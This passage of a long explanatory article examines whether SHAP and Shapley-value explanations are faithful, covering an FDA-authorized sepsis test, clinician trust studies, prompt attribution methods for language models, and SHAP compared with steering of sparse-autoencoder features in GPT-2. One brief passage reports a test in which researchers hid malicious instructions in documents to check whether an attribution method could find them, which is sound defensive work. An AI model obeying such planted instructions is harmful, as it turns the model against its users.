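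The test is useful, because a chart that changed completely after a tiny measurement error would be little help to a clinician. But the FDA summary concludes that the SHAP values are reproducible and "correct", and the test does not support the second claim. Suppose a program ignored the forest and drew each bar in proportion to how far the patient's measurement was from the average. Small errors would barely change most of the bars, so the program could score well on this test even though its chart had nothing to do with the model. It would probably do worst on temperature too, because an error of 1 °C is large compared with the differences between patients.

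The test may also have missed the sampling error. If the software used its fixed seed for all 200 copies, as it does for real patients, it made the same random choices each time, so the estimates could agree closely with one another and still differ from the exact SHAP values.

In a separate analysis, Prenosis shifted one measurement at a time by half its accepted error and recalculated the score, to show that small measurement errors have little effect on it. For example, lowering systolic pressure by about 8 mmHg raised a score of 50 by a little under 2 points on average. Prenosis could also have compared each patient's changes in score with the SHAP chart, but it didn't. The comparison would have shown how often readers would get the direction wrong if they used a bar to predict how the score responds to a change in that measurement.

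The FDA does not require any such comparison. In its order for this test and later devices of the same type, the FDA (2024) requires manufacturers to test the device's accuracy, the reproducibility of its outputs when inputs change, the effect of missing inputs and whether users can interpret the results. Manufacturers must also explain how to interpret the outputs. The FDA does not require evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model.

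### Reading the bars correctly

The FDA's requirement about users led to a study with 30 clinicians, half of them nurses and half physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. None had used the test before. They had a training session and, at least a day later, answered questions about sample results over a video call, with the user manual available. All scored above the pass mark of 90%.

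One item was about whether clinicians found the SHAP values useful for assessing a patient's risk of sepsis. That question fits poorly with the FDA's statement that the bars do not indicate how much importance a clinician should give an input. A clinician who follows that statement strictly could use the bars to understand the score, but not to weigh the evidence about the patient.

*Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (Watson, Staples and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on the same questions. It also had 30 participants, 15 of them nurses, so it may be the same study or a closely related one. Each participant assessed eight real cases and saw the screen with and without SHAP values.

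| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Interpreted the SHAP values correctly | 235 of 240 assessments |
| Reported a better understanding of how the algorithm produced its result | 240 of 240 assessments |
| Preferred the screen with SHAP values | 30 of 30 participants |

The first result is good evidence that clinicians can learn to read this simple chart. Red bars show inputs that raise the score, green bars show inputs that lower it, and longer bars mean larger contributions. This matters because even an accurate explanation doesn't help someone who misunderstands it.

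The figures are less precise than they look because the 240 assessments came from only 30 people, and someone who found the first chart helpful probably found the other seven helpful too. Watson and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 99% to 100% for reports of better understanding. If each person's answers were nearly always the same, the evidence would be closer to 30 independent answers, and the interval would extend down to about 88%, which would still be strongly positive.

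People can also feel that they understand an algorithm when they don't. If the software had mistakenly displayed another patient's bars, the participants could still have identified which inputs the chart showed as raising the score, and they might well have reported that the chart helped them understand the result. The experiment measured how people read and felt about the SHAP values, not whether the values were faithful to the forest. Watson, Updike and colleagues later described the clinical interpretability of the values as "separately validated". That description is reasonable if it means that clinicians can read the values, but it would mislead readers who took it to mean that the explanations are correct.

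Prenosis, which makes the test, also had a direct interest in the results. The paper on the test's development lists Watson and at least three coauthors, Bhargava, López-Espina and Schmalz, as Prenosis staff. The results may still be right, but a study by independent researchers would be more convincing, especially on measures such as preference, where participants may be inclined to give the answer they think the researchers want.

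### Preference and trust

Companies care about explanations partly because they want clinicians to trust their products. Bobby Reddy, the chief executive of Prenosis, told MedTech Dive that many clinicians do not trust AI products and that the company was trying hard to overcome their scepticism, partly by seeking FDA authorisation first.

Clinicians in other studies have also liked SHAP charts. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15 cardiovascular professionals in Germany about a prototype that predicts when heart failure is about to get worse. They showed everyone the same patient's predicted risk, based on seven clinical measurements, with three explanations:

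- a SHAP chart;
- a counterfactual explanation, which describes changes to the inputs that would change the prediction;
- an anchor, which is a short rule that is nearly always enough to produce the same prediction.

Most participants preferred SHAP because the chart was easy to understand. They found the anchors too superficial but valued the counterfactuals as a guide to action. Haas and colleagues warn, however, that using counterfactuals to choose a treatment would require careful limits and interpretation.

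The three explanations describe different aspects of a prediction, so they can emphasise different inputs without contradicting one another. In the small model, SHAP gives lactate 12.5 points for the patient with both findings. A counterfactual would show that a normal lactate lowers the prediction by 30 points. If the hospital raises an alarm at a risk of 12%, high lactate alone could be an anchor, because it is enough to trigger the alarm. All three are correct, but a clinician who expects the SHAP bar to match the counterfactual might decide that one of them is faulty, or trust whichever seems more natural.

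The participants in these interviews therefore preferred SHAP because it gave them a clear overview. Their preference doesn't show that they most needed to know how the prediction is divided among its inputs. Their interest in counterfactuals suggests that they also wanted to know what would change the prediction, and perhaps what would help the patient, though even a counterfactual about the model can't show what would help the patient. Haas and colleagues recommend a quick overview with more detailed explanations available on request. This seems sensible, provided it's clear which question each layer answers.

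Earlier studies that Haas and colleagues review had similar results. In one, ten clinicians looked at ten real COVID-19 cases and favoured SHAP over two alternatives because it seemed simple. In another, 11 clinicians discussed explanations for an invented intensive care dataset and found SHAP the easiest to interpret. Counterfactuals gave them more insight but took more effort. These samples are too small to show how common the preferences are, but the clinicians gave much the same reason for liking SHAP each time.

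Even studies of this size are uncommon. Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 studies of AI in cardiology. Almost half of the studies did not evaluate their explanations, and only 11% used feedback from healthcare professionals.

### Whether decisions improve

Greater trust helps patients only if clinicians rely on the model more when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a model gives the correct result for 80 of 100 patients, and a clinician who rejects a result always makes the opposite decision. Adding a persuasive chart might have the following effect.

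| | Score alone | Score with chart |
|---|---|---|
| Correct results accepted, out of 80 | 56 | 64 |
| Wrong results accepted, out of 20 | 10 | 18 |
| All results accepted | 66 | 82 |
| Correct decisions | 66 | 66 |

The clinicians accept the model's advice much more often, which would look like a success in a study that measured only acceptance, but their decisions are no better. They now catch eight more cases by accepting good advice, but also make eight new mistakes by accepting bad advice.

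When Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested versions of SHAP with analysts who review risky cases, they similarly found that the explanations made the analysts more confident but that no version improved their performance. This is worrying because a confident analyst may be less likely to check a doubtful case or ask a colleague. The analysts were not clinicians making decisions about patients, so the result may not carry over to a hospital, but it does show that users' confidence is not a reliable measure of their performance.

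Haas and colleagues describe an experiment in which some radiologists saw only a model's result, while others also saw heatmaps marking the parts of the image that mattered to the model. Those who saw the heatmaps made more accurate diagnoses but were less likely to overrule the model when it was wrong. Heatmaps differ from SHAP charts, so this is only indirect evidence about SHAP, but any explanation that makes a result look well founded could have the same effect.

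In another study that Haas and colleagues describe, clinicians thought aloud as they considered AI recommendations for treating sepsis. They rated the AI as more useful and reported more confidence when it came with an explanation of the important inputs, but they still weighed parts of the advice against their own judgement instead of accepting or rejecting all of it. A SHAP chart might help with this by showing that a high score depends on an obviously wrong measurement. If a respiratory rate of 63 was a typing error, a long bar beside it would draw the clinician's attention to it.

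Nobody has yet shown that the ImmunoScore's chart has this benefit in practice. The study by Bhargava and colleagues was observational and did not assess the test's effect on clinical decisions, but they report that studies of its effects on decisions and care are under way. Such evidence is often missing in sepsis research. The review *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis* found that 64 studies reported some method of explanation, most often SHAP, but few linked the explanations to treatment decisions or to what clinicians did.

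A trial could show whether the SHAP chart improves decisions by comparing clinicians who see only the score with clinicians who see the score and the chart. Adding a third group that sees charts with incorrect bars would make the trial more informative, and using past cases would avoid putting patients at risk. If the third group made decisions as good as those of the group with correct charts, and reported equally good understanding, any benefit of the chart would have to come from something other than the accuracy of the explanation.

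## Shapley values for the prompts of large language models

The ImmunoScore takes 22 fixed inputs and returns one number, whereas a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, takes a prompt of any length and returns text. It writes the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. To calculate Shapley values for a prompt, researchers must first decide which pieces of text are the players, what to put in place of a withheld piece, and which number represents the reply.

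Published methods make these decisions very differently. Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, treat each token as a player, delete the withheld tokens and measure how closely the wording of the new reply matches the original. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, mostly delete whole sentences and measure the probability that the model would still write its original reply. Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, replace phrases in financial text with neutral ones and measure the change in a sentiment score. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) treats the adjectives in a prompt as players and measures the accuracy of the model's answers. Its values show which adjectives help a model answer correctly but don't explain any single reply.

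### Two sentences that are each enough

Suppose a doctor gives a model a patient's note and asks whether to refer the patient urgently. The note includes the sentences "He has coughed up blood since March" and "A chest X-ray shows a mass in the right lung". The model recommends urgent referral if the note contains at least one of these sentences, and not otherwise. The score is 1 if the reply recommends urgent referral and 0 if it does not.

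| Sentences in the note | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Blood only | 1 |
| X-ray only | 1 |
| Both | 1 |

The simplest way to explain the reply is leave-one-out, which removes one sentence at a time. Removing either sentence leaves the score at 1, so leave-one-out gives neither any credit, and the doctor might conclude that the recommendation was based on something else. Shapley values avoid this mistake by averaging over the orders in which the sentences can be added. Whichever sentence is added first raises the score from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets ½.

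However, each sentence would also average ½ if the model recommended urgent referral only when it had both, because whichever sentence was added second would get all the credit. Leave-one-out distinguishes the two cases, since it gives each sentence 0 when either is enough and 1 when both are needed. Using both methods is more informative than using either alone.

Another solution is to score combinations of words as well as single words. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give the example of the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" from a film review. Methods with one score per word give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", although the praise depends on the two words together. In the referral example, the scores could be +1 for each sentence and −1 for the pair, which would show that the second sentence adds nothing to the first.

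### How each choice changes the values

How the text is divided into players affects how much credit each part gets, even if the note and the model stay the same. Suppose the players are now the X-ray sentence and two phrases from the other sentence, "coughed up" and "blood", and that the model needs both phrases to recognise the symptom. Of the six possible orders of arrival, the X-ray sentence triggers the recommendation in four and each phrase does so in one. The X-ray sentence therefore gets ⅔ and each phrase gets ⅙. Together the phrases get ⅓, whereas the sentence containing them got ½ as a single player.

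Replacing a sentence instead of deleting it changes what the Shapley values compare. Suppose we replace the X-ray sentence with "A chest X-ray is normal", and the model recommends urgent referral for the coughed-up blood in only 60% of its replies. If the score is the share of replies that recommend urgent referral, the Shapley values become 0.3 for the blood and 0.7 for the X-ray. These values compare this patient with one whose X-ray was normal, much as the choice of background data determines the comparison for a risk model.

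The choice of score for the reply matters just as much. Suppose the original reply was "Refer urgently, because he has coughed up blood". Without the sentence about blood in the prompt, the model would still recommend urgent referral because of the X-ray, but it would almost never write those exact words. If the score is the probability of the original reply, the sentence about blood could therefore get nearly all the credit. That correctly explains the wording, but it would mislead a reader who wanted to know why the model recommended urgent referral.

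Similarity scores can also fail to show whether two replies make the same recommendation. TokenSHAP compares the words in two replies and gives less weight to words that many replies contain. Before this weighting, "Refer the patient urgently" and "Do not refer the patient urgently" have a similarity of 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. "This needs an urgent specialist appointment" has a similarity of 0 to the first reply, although it makes the same recommendation. A measure based on meaning should handle paraphrases better, but it would still mix changes in the recommendation with changes in the rest of the reply.

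### A million versions of one note

A note with 20 sentences has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, coalitions. At one second per reply, running the model once on each would take about 12 days. TreeSHAP avoids this growth by using the branches of a decision tree, so it does not work for language models.

Horovicz and Goldshmidt reduce the computation by always testing the prompts that lack exactly one token and adding a random sample of other combinations. For each token, they take the average similarity of the replies with it and subtract the average without it. The result differs from a Shapley value because Shapley's formula weights coalitions by size. When all eight coalitions in the phrase example are used and the values are rescaled to add up to 1, this method gives 0.6 to the X-ray sentence and 0.2 to each phrase, compared with Shapley values of 0.67 and 0.17.

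One test of TokenSHAP inserted random words into prompts, on the assumption that these words should get low scores. The original words scored 0.033 higher on average than the inserted ones. But the difference was 0.017 for a method that assigned scores at random, which cannot distinguish the two kinds of word. The test therefore seems very noisy, and TokenSHAP's advantage is weak evidence in its favor. An inserted word might also change the reply, in which case it should get credit.

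ContextCite needs far fewer runs because it assumes that most sentences hardly matter and that the effects of the others roughly add up. It deletes random sets of sentences, records the log-odds of the original reply each time, and fits a lasso, a linear model that sets many weights to zero. Each sentence's weight is its score. In one example with 98 sentences, a lasso fitted to 32 runs predicted the effects of further deletions well.

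Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on question answering and summarisation with two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. Deleting the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest generally lowered the probability of the model's original statement at least as much as deleting those chosen by leave-one-out or three other methods. They also hid malicious instructions in documents, and ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first more than 95% of the time. The second test is good evidence because the researchers knew which text they planted, although a single instruction that overrides everything else is an easy case.

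A sentence can get a high score without supporting the reply. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sentences that cause a statement from sentences that support it. If a model misread the sentence "His brother does not have lung cancer" in a patient's note and wrote that the patient had a family history of the disease, that sentence should get a high score. The score could help a doctor find the mistake, but someone who took it as a citation would think the note supported the claim.

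SPEX searches prompts of up to roughly 1,000 pieces of text for combinations of up to about five pieces. It needs about 20,000 runs of the language model for a prompt with 100 pieces. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses about a tenth as many. It runs the language model on randomly masked prompts, trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs, and extracts the important combinations from the trees. On average, it predicted the outputs for new masked prompts about 15% to 25% better than a lasso with one score per piece.

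Butler and colleagues also report that SHAP had an R² below 0 in the earlier SPEX tests, meaning that adding up the SHAP values of the remaining pieces predicted the outputs worse than always guessing the average. Even exact Shapley values can fail in this way. Suppose a reply scores 1 when all ten sentences of a prompt are present and 0 otherwise. Each sentence then gets a value of 0.1, so adding up the values predicts a score of 0.5 when half the sentences remain, but the true score is 0. The values still divide the original score correctly, but they are a poor guide to what the model would do with half the prompt.

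### Random replies and the axioms

A language model can give different replies to the same prompt, so a coalition may not have a single value. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, examine what this does to the Shapley axioms. They compare four methods:

- **Fresh calls:** apply Shapley's formula and ask the model for a new reply every time a coalition appears in the calculation.
- **Cached calls:** apply the same formula, but save the first reply for each coalition and reuse it.
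- **Sliding window:** calculate Shapley values within a few neighbouring pieces of text, keep everything outside this window in the prompt, move the window along by one piece at a time and average the results.
- **Leave-one-out:** remove each piece once from the full prompt.

The table shows which axioms they found to hold, with the approximate number of calls for 20 sentences and a window of three.

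| Method | Completeness | Symmetry | Null player | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh calls | Fails | Holds | Holds | 21 million |
| Cached calls | Holds | Holds | Holds | 1 million |
| Sliding window | Fails | Fails | Holds | 144 |
| Leave-one-out | Fails | Holds | Holds | 21 |

Completeness fails with fresh calls because Shapley's formula uses the same coalition more than once. In the referral example, it uses the note with only the blood sentence twice, once to calculate the effect of adding blood first and once to calculate the effect of adding the X-ray second. Suppose the model recommends urgent referral in 80% of its replies to this note and always gives the same recommendation for each of the other three versions. If the first reply recommends urgent referral and the second does not, blood gets ½ and the X-ray gets 1, which add up to 1.5 even though the score rises only from 0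 to 1.

Caching makes the values add up to the right total, but they are still random because they depend on which reply was saved. If the saved reply recommends urgent referral, each sentence gets ½. If it does not, which happens 20% of the time, the blood sentence gets 0 and the X-ray sentence gets 1. The values add up to 1 in either case, and the chart doesn't show that another run could have given different ones. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make the model seem less random than it is in use.

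The two axioms that hold for fresh calls are also weaker than they appear. Naudot and colleagues explain that they apply only to the replies observed. A sentence gets zero credit if adding it never changes the observed score. Suppose the note includes a sentence saying that the patient has two cats, which does not affect the model. If the model recommends urgent referral in half of its replies with or without that sentence, the replies to the two versions will often differ by chance, and the sentence will get credit. Caching does not prevent this, because the two versions of the note are different coalitions with separate replies.

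Averaging many replies for each coalition reduces this error. If the cats were the only player, 100 replies for each version of the note would reduce the typical error in their value to about 0.07. For the full calculation with 20 sentences, 100 replies per coalition would increase the number of calls from about 1 million to more than 100 million.

The sliding window needs far fewer calls than full Shapley values, but it can lose their advantage over leave-one-out. Suppose the blood and X-ray sentences are the first and tenth in the note. With a window of three, one of them is always in the prompt while the other is in the window, so both get zero. If they are the first and second sentences, they get ½ and ¼, although they have the same effect. This is because the first sentence appears in only one window, which includes the second, while the second also appears in a window without the first,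 where it adds nothing because the first is still in the prompt.

Naudot and colleagues tested the methods on GPT-4.1-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. They took lists of symptoms from a public dataset, treated each symptom as a player and asked the model for the most likely disease. They scored each reply by how similar it was in meaning to the reply to the full list, and compared each method's values with their gold standard, the values computed from fresh calls to the model.

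Cached calls agreed with this standard most consistently as the number of symptoms changed, leave-one-out least consistently, and a window of three symptoms fell in between. For lists of 4 to 10 symptoms, the running time of both full Shapley methods grew exponentially with the number of symptoms, while that of leave-one-out and the window grew roughly linearly. This supports using a window when speed matters, at least for short lists.

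The experiment does not show how accurate any of the methods is, because the gold standard is random. Repeating the fresh calls and comparing the two sets of values would show how much agreement is possible. Averaging over many replies would give a better standard. The lists also contain few players, and a method that works for ten symptoms may miss two related sentences at opposite ends of a long note.

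### Evidence from financial text

Chen and Guo conclude that Shapley values reliably explain financial text. Their example uses FinBERT, a small language model that classifies text as positive, neutral or negative. They turn its probabilities into a score from −1 to 1. The statement that a company reported strong earnings for this quarter scores about 0.94. They compare it with the neutral text "The company reported financial statement for this year", which scores about −0.04.

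| Phrase | Replacement | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| strong | (nothing) | 0.95 |
| earnings | financial statement | 0.05 |
| for this quarter | for this year | −0.02 |

The values add up to 0.98, the difference between the two scores, and "strong" gets nearly all of it, as a financial analyst would expect. Chen and Guo also prove that a phrase's Shapley value cannot be negative if the phrase never scores lower than its replacement, whatever the rest of the text, because the value is then an average of differences that are all zero or positive.

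"Reliable" here means that the values satisfy rules like this one, which the researchers derived from financial knowledge. The rule does not work in reverse, since a phrase with a positive value may not be positive in other sentences, as "never fails" shows. FinBERT avoids most of the difficulties with chatbots. It always gives the same probabilities for the same text, its output is easy to express as a number, and three phrases require only eight runs. The result is therefore encouraging for classifiers of short text, but it provides little evidence about Shapley values for a chatbot's reply to a long note.

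### Keeping and deleting sentences

A more direct test is to run the model twice more, once with only the sentences that an explanation selects and once without them. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, applied this test to models that write short biographies from lists of facts. They scored how well each new biography preserved a chosen statement from the original biography, then subtracted the score without the selected sentences from the score with only those sentences. A larger difference indicates a better explanation.

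The referral example shows why this can be a fair test of Shapley values. A method that selects both sentences gets a gap of 1, because the model recommends urgent referral with them but not without them. A method that selects only one gets a gap of 0, because the other sentence is enough for the model to recommend urgent referral. Leave-one-out selects neither and gets −1.

Rezaee and colleagues' results show how much the choice of score matters, although they did not test Shapley values calculated from deleted sentences. They used another language model to judge whether the new text logically implied the statement, and also measured how similar it was in meaning and how likely the original wording was. These are the gaps for Llama-3.1-8B.

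| Method of selecting sentences | Implication | Similarity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, adapted to sentences | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| The researchers' own method | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Llama explaining its own output | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Matching words with the statement | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Random choice | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

Simple word matching did worse than three other methods on implication but much better than all of them on likelihood. Facts that share words with the statement make its exact wording more probable, so the likelihood result partly reflects copying. Shapley values also depend on the score used, and a method that does well under one score could do badly under another.

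Deleting a sentence may also fail to remove the information in it. Without the sentences that LIME selected, the average score for implication was still 0.529. Rezaee and colleagues attribute such scores to facts the models learned in training. This is plausible for biographies, but their score also leaves out the verdict "neither implied nor contradicted", so a text that did not mention the fact could score close to 0.5.

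LIME needed up to 1,000 calls for each prompt. The paper's own method uses 20,000 calls to train a separate program, which then explains new prompts without calling the language model again. After 20 prompts, it needs fewer calls in total than LIME. However, it never checks its explanation of a new prompt against the language model.

### Prompts unlike the training text

Removing text can also create prompts unlike anything in the training data, just as deletion tests on risk models can create impossible patients. Deleting single words can leave fragments such as "He has coughed since". Some methods replace words with a special mask token instead, but an ordinary chatbot is trained to predict the next token, and its training data may not include masked text.

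In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) define faithfulness by two conditions. Agreement requires the scores to predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when someone intervenes on the model. Validity requires that training prepared the model for those interventions. They argue that SHAP and similar methods usually fail the validity condition because the replacements these methods use are unlike the training data.

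Researchers at Guide Labs address this problem by training their model, Steerling-8B, to fill in tokens masked at random in its training text, so a masked token is a normal input for it. They are recommending their own company's model, but the reasoning applies to any model trained this way.

Such training does not make Shapley values satisfy the first condition. In the referral example, values of ½ predict that removing one sentence would lower the score by ½, but the score would stay at 1. Madsen and colleagues define an input token's importance by leave-one-out, which correctly predicts the effect of removing either sentence alone. But adding up its two zeros predicts that removing both would have no effect, when the score would fall to 0. No single score per sentence can predict all three results, even for a perfectly trained model.

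Deleting whole sentences is probably less likely to produce an unrealistic prompt than deleting words. A note without the X-ray sentence still looks like one a doctor might write. But deleting a sentence can leave the next one referring to something that is no longer there, and a model might respond to a missing age by asking for it instead of giving advice. An analyst could read a sample of the shortened prompts and their replies before trusting the Shapley values.

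### Closed models, long reasoning and tools

Many commercial models are closed, so outsiders can send them prompts but cannot examine their workings. Researchers can still compute Shapley values for these models, because the method needs only inputs and outputs, and Kang and colleagues applied SPEX to the closed model GPT-4o mini. But if a company returns only text and no probabilities, researchers have to use similarity scores or verdicts and pay for repeated replies. If the company adds hidden instructions to the prompt, outsiders cannot remove them to measure their effect.

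Explaining an open model is not a safe substitute for explaining a closed one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared how different models' answers to yes-or-no questions changed when sentences were missing from the accompanying text. Every pair of models agreed less about which sentences mattered than about the answers. The median agreement was 0.451 for sentences and 0.168 for single words.

The tests of Shapley values and related methods described above mostly used small models. Naudot and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, and the open chat models that Cohen-Wang, Rezaee and their colleagues tested had at most 9 billion parameters. The results may not carry over to the most capable models of 2026, especially those that write long chains of reasoning before answering.

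Long reasoning makes every call slower. If each reply took 30 seconds, the million versions of a 20-sentence note would take about a year of running time. Reasoning also makes it ambiguous what the calculation should measure. Suppose the model first writes "This could be lung cancer" and then "Refer urgently". If the calculation deletes the X-ray and blood sentences but keeps the model's first sentence, the recommendation may remain just as likely, so the deleted sentences get almost no credit. If the model has to write its reasoning again from the shortened note, the deleted sentences get all the credit.

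Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, object that existing methods link each part of a reply directly to the prompt and ignore the influence of text the model wrote in between. Their method also traces influence through that text, and they report average improvements of up to 40% on tests of faithfulness. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, score the steps within a given chain of reasoning. The number of model runs needed grows only in proportion to the number of steps, and in tests on four reasoning models their scores were more faithful to the models' behaviour than those of other methods. Such scores show which written steps make the later text more likely, but not how the model would have reasoned from a different prompt.

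Tools cause a further difficulty because the list of players can change during the calculation. Naudot and colleagues consider only a single prompt and reply. A model that can search medical records might find an old scan only if a sentence in the note mentions coughing up blood. The scan then affects the recommendation, but it is not a player in coalitions without that sentence. *SkillShapley* (2026) proposes Shapley values for the steps in the skills of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools), which at least provides a list of players in advance. Each coalition would still require a separate run, and if the agent can order tests or send messages, researchers would need to run it in a simulated hospital.

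## Comparing SHAP values with what happens inside a language model

Suppose two language models recommend urgent referral whenever a patient's note contains a sentence reporting coughed-up blood or one reporting a mass on the X-ray. In the first model, either sentence activates an internal representation of lung cancer, which triggers the recommendation. In the second, each sentence triggers the recommendation by its own route. The two models give the same reply as each other to every version of the note, so each sentence has a Shapley value of ½ in both. A developer who wanted to change this behaviour could stop the first model from recommending referral by suppressing its representation of lung cancer, but doing so would not affect the second.

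In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two small networks. In one, the units feed back into each other, and in the other, signals only travel forward. At a fixed delay after the input, both networks produce each output with exactly the same probability, so no number of input-output tests at that delay can distinguish them. Recording a single interior unit identified the right network with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

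Trained language models can also do a task equally well using different parts. He and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, and five models of the same design that differed from one another only in their random seed. The models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave the keys to". All six were at least 98.9% accurate. GPT-2 Small needed at least three attention heads (components that move information between words) to carry the answer reliably, while each of the others needed only two. The models were equally accurate but did not give identical outputs in every case, so their SHAP values could differ too, but those values would not show how many heads were involved.

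### Features and steering

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. The individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning, because a model uses each of them for many unrelated purposes. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite the list as a sum of a few directions from a collection of thousands:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

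Here h is the list of activations, b is a constant, each d is a direction and each a is its strength, which is usually zero. Researchers call these directions features, although they are inside the model and are not its inputs. To label a feature, researchers usually read the texts that activate it most strongly.

Researchers test what a feature does by changing its strength and running the rest of the model on the edited activations. Ablating a feature with a strength of 2 subtracts 2d from the activations, where d is the feature's direction. Steering adds or subtracts a chosen multiple of d.

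A feature found by a sparse autoencoder may not be a concept that the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) generated data from known features. Three of four leading types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, even though they explained about 71% of the variance. On real activations, autoencoders with partly random features scored nearly as well as fully trained ones for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and slightly better for editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). Using a feature to edit the model's behaviour successfully therefore doesn't show that the feature is a concept the model uses.

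Feature labels can also mislead. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes features that were most active where a model said it was an AI. Steering them produced a contemplative voice in one model and a collective "we" in another. However, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that steering can outperform simple baselines when researchers select the features well, though it still describes steering as "controlled" damage to the model, more useful for research than for production.

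### SHAP values for 116 features

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026), Xie and Al-Moubayed tested whether SHAP values could predict the effects of steering. They gave GPT-2 Small single-sentence film reviews and used an autoencoder with 32,768 features to read its activations at layer 7. They then trained two probes, which are classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict from the features at the last token whether a review was positive. A linear probe was right for 76.1% of reviews and a small neural network for 73.5%.

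The main test used 116 features that had a nonzero weight in the linear probe and were active in at least 5% of reviews. Xie and Al-Moubayed calculated each feature's SHAP values for a probe's output, with 100 reviews as the background, and averaged them over 2,000 other reviews. They then steered one feature at a time at the last token and measured how this changed the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as GPT-2's next word. To avoid counting the autoencoder's own errors, they compared each result with a run in which the autoencoder reconstructed the activations but no feature was steered.

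They measured agreement with rank correlations. The importance correlation compares only the sizes of the scores and effects. The direction correlation also accounts for whether the feature favours "wonderful" or "awful".

| Score for each feature | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Weight in the linear probe | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| SHAP, neural-network probe | 0.279 | −0.157 |
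| Integrated gradients, neural-network probe | 0.278 | −0.046 |

Of these results, only the three importance correlations above 0.25 and the direction correlation of 0.410 were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and even these are modest. A rank correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8% of the variation in the ranks, so choosing features to steer by their SHAP values would often miss the most influential ones. SHAP agreed much better with integrated gradients (0.617) than either did with the measured effects, so agreement between explanation methods is poor evidence that their explanations of the language model are correct.

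Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test with ten random draws of 20 features, and none of the 150 individual correlations was significant after correction. SHAP's importance correlation for the linear probe still averaged 0.264 over the ten draws. Twenty features are too few to detect a correlation of that size reliably, so the lack of significance does not show that the relationship disappeared.

### Why the direction test was unfair to SHAP

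The near-zero direction correlation for the linear probe mostly reflects the averaging. In a linear model, a feature's average SHAP value is

weight × (mean in the explained reviews − mean in the background reviews)

The explained reviews and the background reviews came from the same dataset, so a feature's mean strength differs between them mainly by chance. Suppose a feature has a weight of +2 and a mean strength of 0.30 in the explained reviews. If the background mean is 0.33, its average SHAP value is −0.06. With another background sample whose mean is 0.27, the value would be +0.06. The probe's weight is +2 in both cases, so it's not surprising that the weights predicted direction better than the average SHAP values did. The formula is not exact for the neural network, but averaging probably cancels much of the information about direction there too.

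The test's setup may also explain part of the importance correlation. Features with larger natural variation tend to have larger chance differences between the two means, and so larger average SHAP values. Xie and Al-Moubayed also steered naturally stronger features harder. Features with large activations could therefore rank high on both measures, even if GPT-2 did not rely on them more. The researchers also tried steering features by equal amounts, but only with 20 features.

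SHAP values for single reviews are a better test of direction because they don't cancel in an average. For 100 reviews, Xie and Al-Moubayed ablated features that were active in the review and compared the effects with that review's SHAP values. The mean direction correlation was 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the neural network. Single-review values were still a poor guide to direction, though better than the averaged SHAP values, which had correlations of −0.311 and −0.438.

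In another test, the researchers edited sentences to change their sentiment. When they added a clause such as "it was wonderful", SHAP ranked a changed feature above a randomly chosen one 79% of the time. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the rate fell to 52%, barely better than chance. They suggest this is because deleting a word changes many features slightly. Position may also matter, because the added clause is always next to the last token, where the probe reads the activations, while a deleted word could be anywhere in the sentence.

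### The probe and the language model

In this study, SHAP explains the probe's output, while steering measures how changing a feature affects GPT-2's output. For the linear probe, the SHAP values are exact, so calculation errors can't explain their weak agreement with steering. The disagreement could arise because GPT-2 uses the features differently from the probe. Suppose a feature is active in most negative reviews, but GPT-2's later layers don't use it. The probe might give it a large negative weight, and SHAP would correctly show that it matters to the probe, but steering it would not change GPT-2's output. Madsen and colleagues point out that a probe can show that the activations contain certain information, but not that the model uses it.

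The measured effects are also noisy. GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" moved in the expected direction in only 77% of cases when Xie and Al-Moubayed deleted sentiment words, and in 70% when they added them. This noise would lower the correlations even for a perfect ranking of the features.

The study is a useful warning against choosing features for steering by applying SHAP to a probe. It is much weaker evidence about SHAP applied to a language model's own output. Researchers could test that by treating the features as players and GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" as the value of each coalition. The resulting SHAP values, like any others, might still differ from the effects of changing one feature at a time.

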